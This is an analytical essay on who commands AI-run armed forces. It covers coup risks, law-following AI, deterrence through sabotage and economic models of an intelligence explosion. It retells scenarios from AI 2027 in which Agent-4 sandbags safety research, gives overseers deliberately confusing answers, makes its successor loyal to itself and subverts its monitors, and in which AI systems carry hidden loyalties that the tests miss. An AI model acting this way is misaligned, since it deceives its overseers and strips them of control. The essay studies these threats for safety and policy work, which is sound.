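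Exclusive access to AI gives a plotter much less of an advantage if AI stops near human level, because it no longer provides a strategist or hacker that nobody else can match. The plotter gets a very large staff of competent advisers, but presidents and billionaires already have competent advisers, and rivals who reach the same limit soon have the same staff. A government could still keep others from using such AI by law, and the number of AI advisers might matter a good deal.

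The risks can also combine. The study describes a scenario in which the American government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves in 2030 to run its only advanced AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers to him. On the advice of an AI that only he can consult, he has these AI researchers make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The Pentagon tests the resulting drones and tanks thoroughly but doesn't detect the hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

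### The proposed remedies

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would pass through several officers or need several approvals, possibly with a judge able to block them. Armies should also use AI from more than one developer. Having several suppliers offers less protection than it seems to if they all use the same company's AI to design their products.

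On the technical side, they want independent auditors to examine the models, training data and code. Developers should divide the training work between teams and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that people can detect later changes. Developers' security has to stop senior executives as well as foreign spies. Before relying on these safeguards, a developer should have a team test them under realistic conditions by trying to insert a loyalty into a model or get hold of an unrestricted one.

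Other proposals aim to prevent exclusive access. Under these, officials, outside experts and legislators from all the major parties should know what a developer's internal systems can do. Many people should have access to AI that gives strategic advice, and defenders of critical networks should be the first to use a powerful hacking system. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging a country's AI projects into one unless other dangers require it, though they concede that a merger could reduce racing between companies and make theft harder.

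Some of these remedies conflict with what armies want. A commander may distrust a machine that refuses orders he insists are legal, but a machine that never refuses is ideal for a coup. It is also hard to specify what the machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and a determined leader might remove the safeguards one at a time. Davidson and colleagues reply that many usurpers are opportunists who would never try if they did not already have the means. That seems right for some usurpers and is a reason to put the safeguards in place early, but it is less reassuring about a leader who has planned a seizure of power for years.

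### When orders stop binding

All these plots assume that the AI stays loyal to the plotter. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. Someone might win a coup using AI that only appears to obey, then later lose power to it. The result would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than any human hold decisive power.

People often command others who know more than they do. A general can command physicists because he can ask a second physicist, see whether the device works, and dismiss anyone who lies to him. A second opinion on an AI far more able than any person may come from a copy of the same system, or from a weaker one that it can fool. A test is useful only if the AI can't recognise it as a test. The AI also becomes hard to dismiss once it runs the networks, writes the reports and has built most of what might replace it.

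*AI 2027* illustrates these steps with a scenario. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Agent-3, an older and weaker system that checks Agent-4's work, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the probes sometimes raise false alarms. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the rival developer DeepCent two months behind.

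In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 has to design its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask Agent-4 to explain the research, it tells them the work is too complicated and gives needlessly confusing answers, because a clear explanation might help them control it. Good's proviso fails here because the machine knows how people could control it and doesn't tell them.

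Agent-5 then advises ministers, members of Congress and generals. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the systems that monitor it. The chain of command remains, but the people at the top have no independent way of finding out what is happening or what other options they have.

Turing suggested a simpler safeguard in 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*: people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Late in the story, at the end of 2027, Agent-5 might be able to launch an open coup, but people could probably still pull the plug, so it lobbies and trades favours instead. However, people would need to see a reason to cut the power, and by then Agent-5 supplies most of the information they would use to decide.

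Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, likening their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player and noting that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals early AGIs would have. In their scenario, Agent-4 turns out disloyal because its training rewarded success at tasks and could seldom distinguish honest reports from reports that looked honest. Different training might give a different result. They say the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, which suggests that much of its influence comes from people's dependence on it.

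For a human to remain in charge of such a system, alignment would have to produce an AI that carries out orders when nobody can check, reports truthfully in terms its commander can follow, accepts correction or shutdown even when it could prevent them, and builds successors that do the same. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing these dispositions on intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). At 99 per cent, it is about 90 per cent. These figures assume that nobody finds and repairs a failure. Audits are meant to catch such failures, but they take time, and a developer with a rival two months behind has a strong reason to skip them.

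### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The other ending starts from the same committee, suspicious evidence and lead, but OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. According to TBPN Digest's summary, the United States then pools its computing power, outside researchers join the safety work, and OpenBrain returns to designs whose written reasoning people can read, which lets them catch disloyalty as it appears. They eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the oversight committee, a small group of company leaders and officials.

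In the racing ending, Agent-5 gets the government's help to build robot factories. Once it has enough robots to manage without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, sum up the two outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. An AI's obedience does not settle who commands it, and in the better ending its commanders are whoever had a seat on the committee when the technology began to work. Davidson and colleagues would consider that close to the outcome they want to prevent.

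Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the choice to slow down but recommend neither path. A follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), changes two of the assumptions. Agent-4 may not let OpenBrain shut it down, and OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, which the scenario presents as closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026. If capability doubles monthly, a one-month lead makes OpenBrain twice as capable as its competitors, whereas a six-month lead would make it 64 times as capable. It would then be much harder for one company to dominate the others, but there would be several very capable systems to control instead of one.

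In 2026 they published their own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after about a decade of work on alignment and on spreading power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for a verified slowdown of this kind, in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly rather than in "just a single year".

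### Seizure and sabotage

A government can act before a company becomes stronger than its army. Early in an explosion the company depends on the state's courts, electricity and police protection, and soldiers can enter its offices. In *AI 2027* the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but settles for the joint committee after employees protest. It also plans, if America's lead is in danger, to take other companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Seizing the project early enough would probably stop a chief executive from taking over the country, but it would also give the strongest AI to a head of state who already commands the army.

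Foreign governments have no police powers over a developer in another country, but they can threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have reason to stop any state from building superintelligence, because a state that kept control of it could undermine them and a state that lost control would endanger everybody. Rivals could use anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres, and the threat alone might persuade a state not to race.

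Whether rivals would carry out the threat depends on timing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability *q* that a project is about to put it at another's mercy, which would do it harm *V*. Sabotage would work with probability *s* and bring retaliation that does harm *C*. The rival gains by attacking if *sqV* is greater than *C*. As an invented example, let *V* be 100 and *C* be 20. Early on, when the project looks like ordinary commercial research, *q* might be 0.1 and *s* 0.8, which gives 8, so the rival waits. Later *q* might be 0.5 and *s* 0.6, which gives 30, so it attacks. Later still, the rival may be almost sure of the danger, but the AI now guards its own datacentres and has copies in many places. With *q* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.1, the result is 9, so the rival no longer gains by attacking. The threat is believable only in the middle period, which a fast explosion might shorten to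 a few weeks.

A common objection is that rivals may not see that period coming. In *AI 2027*, China tracks OpenBrain's progress through spies until American investigators catch the last one, and the United States reassures its allies with glimpses of obsolete models. A government that has to guess may strike at a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also do too little, since destroying chips does not destroy what researchers have learned. An attack on datacentres could also start a war between nuclear powers. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently doubt that states would go that far. In their scenario, the Pentagon draws up a plan to strike Chinese datacentres, but opponents of a pause regard such strikes as extreme and unlikely. The race continues after China asks for a treaty.

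In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of the doctrine in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone approves, and the useful task is to find measures that make this temptation stabilising. Their account of motives is persuasive, but they make a weaker case that a government could recognise the danger and act on it within weeks, which no state has yet had to do.

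If deterrence did work, it would keep every state short of superintelligence and so hold AI near human level by force. Armies could still buy near-human machines. A foreign government that watches for runaway AI projects has no particular reason to care whether an army's machines obey a president, a parliament or a general.

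## The view that law and institutions can still decide who commands

The third camp thinks a country's own laws can still decide whether its army's machines obey a president, a parliament or a general. Its members accept that machines could replace soldiers, but deny that whoever is closest to the machines could then do as he liked. The fullest case for this view in the thread under *The benevolence of the butcher* came in a series of replies to dr_s, apparently all by Paul Christiano.

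### Rights on paper

Christiano granted dr_s's economic premise. In the long run, he wrote, machines will do anything a person can do for less than it costs to keep a person alive, so human labour will have almost no market value. He did not accept that people would therefore lose their political power.

Christiano's main argument was that owners depend on the law. The owner of a steelworks cannot physically hold it against the people who work there. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of what a capitalist has is legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will enforce it. Hired guards don't help, because they have no more reason to obey their employer than soldiers have to obey a king. If power went to whoever was physically indispensable, workers or managers would have taken the factories long ago. Christiano thought dr_s's argument for the triumph of the robot owners could also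 be used to argue for an inevitable workers' revolution, and he found the workers' version more persuasive.

Christiano argued that power mostly perpetuates itself. The people who make decisions today arrange to keep making them, and everybody else goes along because they expect others to. He thought a democracy in which nobody's labour was worth anything might still be more stable than the old monarchies, because it would have fewer plausible challengers and a better way of settling who rules next. He doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60 per cent of national income rather than zero. He also thought American democracy was reasonably likely to collapse at some point, for other reasons.

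Obedient AI would make these formal rights matter more. Today officials, police officers and sergeants carry out the law, and each has some discretion over what happens. Machines that reliably do what their designers intended would leave less room for discretion, so a vote in parliament could lead more directly to action. But discretion also lets people refuse. Christiano acknowledged that the possibility of a revolution or a coup now acts as a check on governments, and said formal checks would have to replace it. He also thought armies would find AI much harder to inspect than a physical weapon, and that without alignment the risk of a coup should keep them from using it at all.

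In reply, dr_s argued that legal rights last only while the parties need each other. Kings held power because their lords trusted them to keep the peace, and King John, Charles I and Louis XVI faced revolts when they lost that trust. Once firearms and industry had made feudalism unnecessary, most kings lost their thrones or became figureheads. Democratic institutions might likewise survive for a while "out of inertia". dr_s added that a worker with a tolerable life who joins a revolution risks death for a result that may be worse, while owners of a loyal robot force would risk very little by breaking the arrangement and can get most of what they want by lobbying.

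History alone is not enough to dismiss Christiano's case, because formal power often outlasts its physical basis. Singh's work on coups supports Christiano's point about expectations, though it also shows how quickly they can change. Machines would not act on those expectations, because an automated unit obeys whoever holds valid credentials. The rights that matter would therefore be the ones its designers had built in.

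### The usurper who already has the army

Christiano was confident that a government would notice and stop a private robot army. That is reasonable, but it does not address his critic's main worry, that a government might misuse its own robot army. Christiano agreed that a coup is easier when nobody has to coordinate a crowd, and had listed this among the changes to prepare for.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson distinguished military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers seize power abruptly. In an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with supporters and changes the law until no check remains, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well. He said that American soldiers are now strongly opposed to breaking the law, but that current law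 might allow the government to program their robot replacements to follow only the commander-in-chief.

Legislators, judges, opposition parties and some officers have a motive to prevent that. They would have to act before the army bought the machines, while the danger still looked hypothetical.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Christiano observed that AI which can serve one person can also follow the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop that idea into a proposal that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the user wants something else. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives their definition of an agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. That describes AI near human level, and a good deal of military work is desk work, including selecting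 targets and drafting orders.

The law normally restrains a weapon through the person who uses it, such as a soldier, who must refuse to commit a crime. If a machine replaces the soldier, that duty disappears unless somebody transfers it. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the AI itself without giving it the rights of a person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado looks to Spanish law for a comparable legal status. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that a government should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it public power.

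Suppose a commander orders an automated unit to clear a public square and fire on anyone who stays. The unit would have to check whether the commander has authority, whether the law permits the action, and whether the facts are as the commander describes them. A massacre is easy to recognise as a crime, but the orders in a coup may look routine, such as guarding the parliament building, letting nobody in, or cutting off a telephone exchange. Human soldiers generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and a machine held to the same standard would probably obey these orders.

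A stricter standard produces false alarms. In an invented example, a force receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful. A system that catches 95 per cent of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of lawful ones would refuse about 1,010 orders, of which nine or ten would be unlawful. Commanders would soon demand an override, and would have good reason to use it about a thousand times a year. Whoever held the override could also use it to force through the unlawful orders the system had refused.

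Somebody also has to interpret the law in disputed cases. If the defence ministry's lawyers do it, the executive judges its own orders. A court is more independent but may be too slow for a battle, though most domestic deployments leave time for a judge. An AI that relied on its own reading would hold a power nobody voted to give it. The best arrangement may be to allow fast decisions under military rules abroad and require outside approval for force at home. A president could still try to avoid that approval by describing a domestic opponent as a foreign threat.

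Control over updates matters at least as much. A machine that refuses illegal orders offers little protection if the commander who gives them can later replace its instructions. The safeguard therefore requires that other people approve changes and that outsiders can confirm which version is running. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes several such measures.

Even machines that reliably refuse to help a plotter may not stop him. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. To stop him, the others would have to resist, and somebody would have to decide when. If machines made that decision, the guardianship dilemma would apply to their software.

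In an executive coup, the leader changes the law before giving the order. If a packed court has approved closing a newspaper, a law-following AI might help close it. Designers could tie the AI to the constitution as it stood on some earlier date, but then it would not follow amendments that a later majority lawfully adopted. Law-following AI therefore protects less well against a gradual takeover through changes to the law than against sudden, open illegality, which mature democracies already resist fairly well.

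All of this also assumes that developers can make the disposition last. Hernandez Delgado doubts that current techniques can, and the same doubt applies to machines meant to obey a president.

### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give another reason to think institutions will have time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factory owners had to rebuild their plants and reorganise work around it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products. Laboratories can invent methods quickly while hospitals, banks and ministries are slow to adopt the products, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

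They also distinguish capability from power. An AI may be very capable and still have little power if people limit its permissions, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down. They expect much human work to shift towards such supervision. In a guide to the essay published later that year, they stressed that "normal" does not mean the effects will be small or predictable.

The essay leaves a large gap on command of armed force because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Hospitals face lawsuits if they adopt a bad system, but an army may lose a war because it adopted a good one too late. Military secrecy also removes some of the public scrutiny that slows civilian adoption. Peacetime procurement is slow, but the war in Ukraine shows that armies can adopt cheap drones in months when they have to. Their argument about control applies to military AI better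 than their argument about speed does. Organisations can decide what permissions a military system has, although the person who runs the organisation can also decide this.

### Anthropic and the defence department

In early 2026, the US defence department was in a dispute with one of its contractors, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use. The department had a serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide what the army may do within the law.

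Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. He said existing models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered personal data into a picture of someone's life. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included comparable limits.

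Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute.

Anthropic refused to supply its product on the department's terms. It lost the department as a customer but did not stop it from buying AI elsewhere. The judge could restrain the government's retaliation, but she had no power to make the department accept Anthropic's limits. Congress could have written those limits into law for every supplier. The existing American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is a defence department directive, which the department can revise.

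A supplier's refusal constrains a government more when nobody else offers anything as good. If AI stays near human level and several companies sell similar systems, a government can usually find one that agrees. After an explosion, the leading company might be able to enforce its refusal. But a company that can deny a government the world's strongest AI may also be able to threaten that government, which is the second camp's worry.

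### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other press reports describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

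An auditor who found that a chief executive had exclusive control of a powerful model could object, and a board committee could act on the objection. That might stop a plot inside a company, provided that the auditor saw the right systems and the board was independent of the executive. If the company ignored both the auditor and the committee, the accord would not let a court intervene. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. That person may help restrain a company, but would be poorly placed to restrain the president who chose them.

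The reported commitments cover how developers govern themselves, not whose orders a military system should follow or who may change its instructions. A legislature could make audits compulsory and extend them to the armed forces. The accord might make that easier by getting companies used to inspection, but it might also give them a reason to say that legislation is unnecessary.

### If AI outpaces the courts

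Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court and much faster than legislatures usually act. *AI 2027* describes a stage at which AI makes research 25 times faster. At that rate, 17 days would bring about 14 months of progress at the old pace. A court could still rule on the dispute, but the AI system involved might be obsolete by then.

Rules already built into machines and procedures would hold up better than rules that require a new decision each time. If two officials must approve any change to a weapon's instructions, for example, the instructions stay the same until both agree, however long they take. Limits on chips, factories and weapons purchases would also still have some effect, because building things takes time even if research does not. These protections could fail if the AI found a way around them, or if its advice persuaded the officials to approve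 whatever it proposed.

The state would also still want to prevent a private seizure of power, though it might no longer be able to notice one. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of Kokotajlo's team in arguing that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. People who disagree about whether one is likely can agree on that, and on not giving AI control of critical systems until they know more.

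Christiano's argument applies only to aligned AI, because formal authority over a machine matters only if the machine obeys it. If a superintelligence does obey, a constitution that already divides control of it could still decide who commands, perhaps more exactly than any constitution has before. That division of authority among humans would not settle who commands a superintelligence that disobeys.

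## Whether AI that does AI research would set off an explosion

A judge who rules within weeks can restrain an AI developer if the developer's systems change little in that time. How much they would change depends on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. Better AI would do the research faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects.

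### The growth model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, or compute. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that recent writers have applied to AI, efficiency improves at the rate

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

The constant *δ* measures researchers' productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent *β*, which is above 0, accounts for the easy ideas running out. If *β* is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by about a quarter (2^−0.4 is 0.76). With human researchers, the growth rate of *A* therefore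 falls unless their number keeps growing.

Software that does research changes this, because more efficient software amounts to more researchers. With a fixed stock of compute *C*, AI labour is *L* = *C* · *A*, and substituting this into the formula gives

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of *A* now raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, because the extra labour multiplies it by 1.52 and the scarcity of ideas multiplies it by 0.76. Growth accelerates whenever *λ* is greater than *β*.

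Many writers state the same condition using the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. In this model *r* equals *λ*/*β*, so growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the example, *r* is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is 1.2 in the example. The two definitions are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1.

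Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *λ* − *β* at 0.2, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and after five of them the doubling time is three months. The first five doublings take about 23 months and the next five about 12, so the software becomes a thousand times as efficient in just under three years. With *λ* − *β* at −0.2, progress continues but slows, because each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. After five doublings the doubling time is a year, and the thousandfold gain takes ten years.

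A fading loop can still begin with a surge. Suppose that *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.6, so that *r* is only 0.67, and that automation suddenly multiplies a developer's research labour by 100. Progress becomes 6.3 times as fast (100^0.4), and the doubling time drops from six months to about one. It then lengthens, returning to nearly six months after 13 doublings. Those doublings take about 32 months, instead of six and a half years at the original pace. The developer could open up a large lead over its rivals without setting off an explosion in the model's sense, and the second camp's fears about a leading developer depend on little more than such a lead.

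*A* measures efficiency, not intelligence. The model assumes AI that already does research as well as a person, and this research lets the same chips run more of the same AI. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but notes that nobody has yet modelled that properly.

### Waiting for chips

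The formula leaves out experiments. Researchers usually have to train some models to test an idea for training them better, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that automating the research effort would not by itself bring enormous progress. Tom Davidson, who takes the possibility of an explosion much more seriously, told the same outlet that limited compute was the strongest objection to it. Erdil also said that AI was very far from doing fairly simple software engineering on its own. That judgement is now out of date, but his point about chips does not depend on it.

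Labour may be able to replace some compute. Good researchers design smaller experiments, or guess correctly which ones to skip. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which here is roughly the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If *σ* is above 1, the two are substitutes, and labour can keep progress going while compute stays fixed. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits useful research effort however many AI researchers there are.

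In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how this changes the threshold. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is still that *λ* exceeds *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, *λ* is first multiplied by labour's share of the work. Giving compute and labour equal weight in the worked example cuts *λ* from 0.6 to 0.3, below the 0.4 for *β*, so the loop fades instead of accelerating. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. A constant number of human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

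They estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the developers used far more of it per employee. This suggests that they substituted compute for researchers, and it gives a *σ* of 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best models of the day. The price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages, yet developers still shifted their spending towards experiments. On this measure, *σ* is −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

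The estimates conflict because Whitfill and Wu do not know whether the relevant input is compute or large experiments, as they acknowledge, and their data cannot settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments a developer could run never changed, which is a serious weakness in a calculation about the effect of that number. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

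*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites a very different estimate of how developers use their chips. Epoch AI found that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Developers with plenty of staff evidently still wanted many experiments, which suggests that chips matter a good deal, but the estimate doesn't show to what extent better researchers could do without them.

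Training may also need more chips as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. Efficiency in the main stage of training rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by either the level of the algorithms, *A*, or *T*, whichever is smaller. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at *T*² until somebody builds more datacentres. Governments can see datacentres being built and can refuse them power or permits, so they would have much more time to act if the loop depended on construction than if it ran entirely in software.

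### Other weak links

Human work could also slow the loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its Claude models wrote more of the code. Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only five times as fast. A developer in a race will be tempted to let AI do the reviewing too. That would remove the constraint, but it would also remove one of the last stages at which an employee might notice a secret loyalty.

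Data may also run short. On a podcast that Transformer quotes, Erdil said that the real world contains an enormous amount of detail that has to be observed because nobody can work it out by reasoning. Davidson was less sure that this would hold back AI research in particular, because the most useful data for it are examples of people doing AI research, which developers produce themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of building a model than with others, so that progress comes in spurts. If a routine uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, AI can at best make it twice as fast, and further gains have to come from elsewhere. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and much more slowly at everything else. The feedback loop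 needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it might produce an AI that is superb at breaking into a rival's drones but no better than an average colonel at judging which officers to trust. Such an AI would be hard to classify as either near-human or superintelligent.

### Generation time

In the accelerating example, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. At that point *A* becomes infinite in the formula, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one in reality. Researchers in the field expect the formula to fit for a while and then fail.

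Ord's paper of August 2026 shows that part of the trouble comes from treating improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain went straight back into research. In practice an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that *A* can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains keep adding up without limit.

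In 1985 the computer scientist Solomonoff gave an example in which computer speed doubles in two years, and the faster computers then do the research for the next doubling in one year and the one after in six months. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, speed grows without limit within four years, a singularity. Generations that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't produce a singularity, because their total length has no limit even though each is shorter than the last. If generation time never falls below some minimum, no gain per generation is large enough to produce one either.

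Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but a better training process takes months to develop and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole system, and the possible improvements to that part would soon run out.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite efficiency but still allows an explosion. Suppose that each generation in the worked example doubles efficiency and that no generation can take less than a month. After 13 doublings, a little over three years in, the doubling time has fallen to a month, and it stays there. By month 46, when the continuous formula gives infinity, the software is about a million times as efficient as at the start, if nothing else has stopped it. Ord expects growth to follow this general pattern, speeding up, settling at a fast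 steady rate and eventually levelling off. He also points out that a plain tenfold speed-up, such as Hendrycks and colleagues consider, could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change.

People can measure generation time and lengthen it, though they can't change how scarce ideas are. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times. A law requiring two weeks of outside testing before any new model could work on its successor would also make each generation take at least two weeks, if developers obeyed it.

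### Estimating the returns

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier central estimates that Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

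Tadepalli argues that an explosion depends on capability as well as efficiency. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a star of the field, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If capability grows too slowly, the tasks that only people can do become a growing bottleneck. If efficiency grows too slowly, AI takes on new tasks but has less compute for each one.

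Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Given the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans. After removing the growth that came from bigger training runs, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

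The 3.45 estimate of capability returns is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses a task's length to measure its difficulty. An AI that can do a day's programming may still be unable to choose which project to pursue, even if a good researcher could do so in ten minutes. Ord warns that a model's time horizon could in principle become infinite even if the model lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning, since METR's tasks do not test for those. When Tadepalli lets all the uncertain inputs vary, the median estimate drops to 2.01.

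When the inputs are drawn at random from their plausible ranges, both returns are above 1 in 49 per cent of draws, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, so an explosion probably depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model omits experimental compute, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu could not resolve, so an explosion may be less likely than these results imply. It also omits AI with better research judgement than any human, which might make an explosion more likely.

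Returns barely above 1 would produce a very gentle explosion. In the simple growth model with *β* at 0.4, an *r* of 1.07 makes each doubling take 0.98 times as long as the last, so the doubling time halves only after 36 doublings. Other limits would almost certainly take effect before then. With an *r* of 2, which is also inside Tadepalli's interval, the doubling time halves after two and a half doublings. We therefore cannot tell from current data whether the loop would fade, accelerate imperceptibly, or accelerate too fast for any parliament to keep up.

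### How strong the loop is now

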